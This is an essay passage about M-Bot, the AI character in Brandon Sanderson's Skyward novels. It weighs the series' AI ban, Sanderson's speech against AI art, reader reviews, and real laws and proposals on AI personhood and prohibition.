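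The commenter was right to worry, because in *Defiant* the slugs are fully intelligent, and their keepers torture or kill the ones that "malfunction", as TV Tropes puts it. While captive, Spensa meets a slug she names Comfort, who reveals that thousands of captive slugs support one another through a secret emotional network. When Comfort tries to get a message to Jorgen, Winzik has the slug executed. Later, in the battle for the Superiority's communications hub, the slugs that block enemy hyperjumps at first refuse Jorgen's offer of escape because they would have to leave the others behind.

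After the war the slugs become citizens, and they decide when each species may travel between the stars again. In *Blightfall*, one of the slugs narrates five short chapters, which The Bookish Elf (2026) thought were the sharpest in the book.

The Superiority tolerates thirty thousand cytonic minds at its communications hub, as long as they are kept in boxes and obey, so it doesn't object to cytonic minds as such.

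### Precaution or taboo?

The ban on AI is mostly a taboo. People who know the reason for a precaution can adjust it as they learn more, as the Superiority does with travel. Its experts know that hyperjumps draw delvers, and that a hyperslug can distract them by projecting a kind of scream into another part of the nowhere, so the government allows hyperjumps under strict control.

AI supposedly causes the same problem, yet nobody seems to look for a similar solution. The characters could find out how much noise one AI makes, or whether a slug could hide it, but they just repeat that AI is dangerous.

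Somebody may once have known the full reason. A person who had heard what happened to Jason's AI might well have wanted a law against building another, and the explanation could have been lost over the centuries while the law stayed. Or the Superiority may never have known, and its officials may have noticed only that AI attracts delvers. *Cytonic* makes this a little more likely, since the decisive memory was deep in the delvers' territory. In either case, officials who know only that AI attracts delvers have no reason to care whether an AI is grieving or alone.

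## How does M-Bot compare with real AI, for Sanderson and for his readers?

Sanderson is much fonder of M-Bot than of real AI. In Underlined's *Brandon Sanderson Answers Your Questions About Skyward*, he told readers that M-Bot was "definitely" his favourite character to write in *Skyward*. In a speech in late 2025, he said his stomach turns when he hears about AI songs and prose that pass for human work. The two attitudes are fairly consistent, since his main complaint about today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, is that nothing they make can change them, and M-Bot changes a great deal. But the speech never mentions M-Bot or *Skyward*, so this comparison is an inference from the books.

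### From dragon to spaceship

M-Bot started out as a substitute for a dragon. In Publishers Weekly's *Q & A with Brandon Sanderson*, from around the first novel's release, Sanderson says he had always wanted to write a "boy and his dragon" story like Jane Yolen's *Dragon's Blood*, and that the idea shifted towards "a girl and her spaceship". He told Underlined that he had been working on it, on and off, since about 2012. One of the two scenes he had in mind from the start was Spensa's first sight of the ship.

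Sanderson also needed somebody for Spensa to talk to. Her people have been at war for so long that it has distorted their whole society, and he wanted an outsider who could question this, even if only through jokes. An alien could have filled this role. He told Publishers Weekly that he doesn't really go into books with a message, so the first novel probably isn't meant as an argument about AI. It came out four years before ChatGPT, when few readers had used a machine that could hold a conversation.

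### Sanderson's case against AI art

Sanderson gave the speech *The Hidden Cost of AI Art* at Dragonsteel Nexus, his company's annual convention, and published the text on 30 January 2026 (Sanderson, 2026). He begins with the film critic Roger Ebert, who declared in 2010 that video games could never be art. Sanderson thinks Ebert was wrong because he didn't understand games, and worries that he himself might now be misunderstanding something new.

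Sanderson doesn't claim that AI art is always bad. An AI-generated song, "Walk My Walk", had recently topped Billboard's chart of digital country songs, and he found it catchy. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence had posted short passages by novelists and by an AI without labeling them, and readers couldn't tell them apart. Sanderson couldn't either, even though one of the novelists was Robin Hobb, whose work he admires. He says AI is still poor at writing whole books but grants that it may one day write better ones than his.

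Sanderson then goes through some common objections to AI art and decides that none of them is really his. He would still dislike it if the models used little energy, or if companies trained them without any copyrighted work. He also considers whether he just hates to see a machine replace a person, and discusses John Henry, the railroad worker of American legend who beats a steam drill in a contest and dies of the effort. Sanderson admires Henry but would choose the drill, and he is happy to drive through tunnels that machines have dug.

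Sanderson finds his answer by thinking about Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who paints, writes poetry and tries to become a comedian. Sanderson rooted for Data as a viewer and says he would applaud a real Data, so he doesn't object to machines making art as such. In his view, Data made art "because he wanted to grow", whereas a language model doesn't want anything from the work.

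Sanderson draws the rest of his argument from his early career. At nineteen he began his first novel, *White Sand Prime*, by hand in large notebooks. He calls it truly awful, equal parts *Dune*, *Les Misérables* and *The Wheel of Time*, and says that anyone in the audience could get a current model to produce something better. But he learned enough from writing it and the next four books to write *Elantris*, his sixth. He considers the author a more important product of this work than the finished book, which he sees as a kind of receipt for it.

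There are two independent arguments here. One is that if you prompt a machine to write your novel, you miss the struggle that would have made you a novelist. The other is that the machine "cannot be changed by that creation" and doesn't care whether it is writing a shopping list or a story about a death in the family.

Sanderson limits the second argument to language models, "at least the ones operating right now". This is sensible, because whether a machine learns from its own work depends on how people build and run it. The first argument applies to any AI. If Spensa got M-Bot to write her a poem, she would learn nothing about poetry, however much M-Bot learned.

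The claim about today's machines is also only partly right. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers its makers set by training it. Writing a story for a user doesn't change them, so in that sense Sanderson is correct. During training, though, companies often have a model produce many attempts at a task, score them, and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. A model's own work can therefore change it, whereas the speech suggests that the only way is to feed it more copyrighted books. Whether the model cares about improving is a separate question, and probably the one that matters more to Sanderson.

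In *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, likes this account but offers another. He sees art as communication, in which the artist conveys a complicated state of mind to an audience through a page or a canvas. On this view, a novel by a language model is absurd because there is no state of mind behind it. Newport's account puts less weight on effort, so a poem that came easily would still count as art if the poet had something to communicate.

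### Would M-Bot pass Sanderson's test?

M-Bot mostly passes, although he isn't an artist like Data. His closest equivalents to art are comedy and impersonation. In *Cytonic* he grades his own attempts at acting human, and Whitney and Vest quote him deciding that a rescue doesn't need a scale because it's "pretty much pass/fail". This is practice in Sanderson's sense, since M-Bot does something badly, notices, and tries again. He has to say his sighs aloud in *Starsight*, but can pass for a delver by *Defiant*.

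M-Bot also shares the motive that Sanderson admires in Data, which is wanting to know what he is. Once he can move around on his own, he experiments with self-determination. He would probably satisfy Newport as well, because when he shouts at Spensa in the jungle, he has a state of mind and badly wants her to understand it.

The M-Bot of the first novel is harder to distinguish from a language model. He says his personality is a program to make him easier to work with, and companies give chatbots a friendly manner for much the same reason. But he carries one day's experience into the next, and by the end of the book that experience has led him to rewrite his own code.

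In the speech, Sanderson describes Data as a being without emotions who wanted to grow, but it's not obvious that anyone can want something without feeling anything. A reader who had studied AI argued in a comment on Reactor that an android who says "I want" has already expressed an emotion. If that's right, Sanderson was rooting for a machine with feelings, and Data is more like M-Bot than Sanderson's description suggests.

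The same reader had a less flattering theory, that people love such robots because the robots admire them and don't compete with them. Data could outdo any human at almost anything, yet he considers humans his ideal, and the reader doubted that anyone would enjoy competing with him for a job. M-Bot is charming in a similar way at first, because he is a superb ship who needs a teenager to fly him and worries about mushrooms. He becomes less convenient later, and some readers liked him better for it.

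Sanderson's test is about what art does for the artist, and neither passing nor failing it would settle whether M-Bot is a person. Someone who can't form new memories might paint every day and keep nothing from it, but could still be hurt and would still matter. A chess program that trains on its own games is changed by what it makes, yet hardly anyone thinks it minds losing. Sanderson's remark that the machine doesn't care does bear on personhood, but he doesn't say how he would check it.

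### What readers made of M-Bot

The books have sold well. *Skyward* entered the New York Times list of young adult hardcovers at number three and stayed for six weeks, according to *Sanderson’s Starsight Hits #1 on the New York Times!* (2019), an announcement by his literary agency, JABberwocky. *Starsight* reached number one on the same list, although the agency calls it the hardcover fiction list. On Brightly, the publisher describes *Cytonic* as a New York Times bestseller but doesn't give its position.

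JABberwocky's *SKYWARD is a New York Times Bestselling Series* (2023) reported that *Defiant* put the series at number four on the newspaper's children's series chart. That chart ranks whole series, so the position doesn't mean that the last book sold worse than the first. JABberwocky's *BLIGHTFALL is an Instant NYT Bestseller* (2026) lists the sequel, *Blightfall*, at number two among young adult hardcovers. On Goodreads, *Skyward* had about 168,000 ratings by March 2026, and roughly nine in ten were four or five stars.

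Reviews are more informative about M-Bot than these numbers. The reviewers, who are critics and fans rather than scholars, disagree about how seriously to take him. Kirkus Reviews (2019) called him a "comic-relief sidekick AI" but listed him first among the supporting characters in *Starsight* who are searching for an identity. Licklider (2023), on a personal blog, thought M-Bot and Doomslug provided the most interesting material in *Cytonic*, even though the book is very much Spensa's.

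Whitney and Vest were more emotional about it. Whitney called M-Bot's growth a highlight of the third novel, adopted his line "I need a cactus break" as a catchphrase, and concluded that he had shown himself to be "both alive and virtuous". Vest cried at his apparent death and insisted that Spensa had to get him back. As Sanderson's test readers, they were likely to be sympathetic, but their praise was specific. They liked that M-Bot became more than his code, which is close to what Sanderson wants from an artist.

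The most common complaint about the later books is that Spensa spends too long away from the friends she made in the first one. Novel Notions' *Book Review* of *Defiant* says this spoiled *Cytonic* and the novellas but was tolerable in *Starsight*. The reviewer makes an exception for M-Bot, whose friendship with Spensa continues. Mogsy (2023), in *#SciFiMonth Review*, called *Cytonic* perhaps the weakest of the four for much the same reason and was delighted to have the flight back together in *Defiant*. Whitney and Vest found the pirates of *Cytonic* hard to bond with because this was the third new team and they knew Spensa would leave it.

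Kirkus Reviews (2021) objected instead that *Cytonic* was too heavy on character development "to fly at speed". M-Bot's anger and slow forgiveness are a large part of that development, so the material some readers valued most may have slowed the book down for others. Not every reader gets attached to him. The Novel Notions reviewer never felt deeply invested in the main characters and preferred Spensa's grandmother and the slugs.

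Readers have often compared M-Bot with other fictional machines. In her list for Reactor, Whitney imagines him discussing shoes with Iko, the fashion-loving android of Marissa Meyer's *Lunar Chronicles*, and watching serials with Martha Wells's Murderbot, a security unit that has hacked its own controls. Her best match is Sidra, from Becky Chambers's *A Closed and Common Orbit*, an AI designed to run a whole ship who has to adjust to a single body. M-Bot has to make a similar adjustment when he moves into the drone.

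Readers can love M-Bot without liking real AI. On Newport's view of art, a reader who cries over M-Bot has received a state of mind from Sanderson, who is human. The same reader could, without contradiction, refuse to read a language model's novel about a lonely spaceship.

### Real laws on personhood

Utah, where Sanderson lives, passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies there to recognise an AI such as M-Bot as a legal person. The law also excludes animals, plants, land and bodies of water from legal personhood. Idaho passed a similar law in 2022, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient.

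Legal personhood mainly concerns matters such as owning property and going to court, which is not quite what M-Bot worries about. Companies have it, although nobody thinks a company can suffer, and a state could deny it to AI and still accept that someone might wrong an AI. The Ohio bill is closer to the question in the novels, because it would settle by law whether a machine can feel anything. None of these measures makes it a crime to build or run an AI, whereas in the Superiority M-Bot's existence is illegal, so he never gets as far as asking for rights.

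When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025, it said there was no scientific consensus on whether AI systems could be conscious or have experiences that deserve consideration. That August it gave some of its models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. M-Bot does something similar when he flies away from Spensa in the middle of an argument, but he decides for himself when to leave, while Anthropic's models can do so only in the cases the company allows. It is also much clearer who would be wronged if M-Bot were mistreated, since he is one individual with one history, whereas a company can run the same model in many separate conversations at once.

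### A real call for prohibition

The nearest real counterpart to the Superiority's ban is an October 2025 public statement by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The reasons given included the loss of people's livelihoods, freedoms and control over their future, threats to national security, and possible human extinction.

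M-Bot would probably be legal under such a ban. In the 2019 fan thread that guessed the delvers were AIs, ILuvHats sorted machines into three real-world categories: narrow AI, which does one kind of task; general AI, roughly comparable to a human mind; and superintelligence. ILuvHats put M-Bot in the second category and the delvers in the third. The Superiority's law doesn't make this distinction, and treats M-Bot as the same kind of danger as the planet-eating delvers.

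The statement also set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Superiority's ban has no such conditions. The signatories also wanted to stop something nobody had built yet, so their proposal didn't require anyone to take an existing mind apart.
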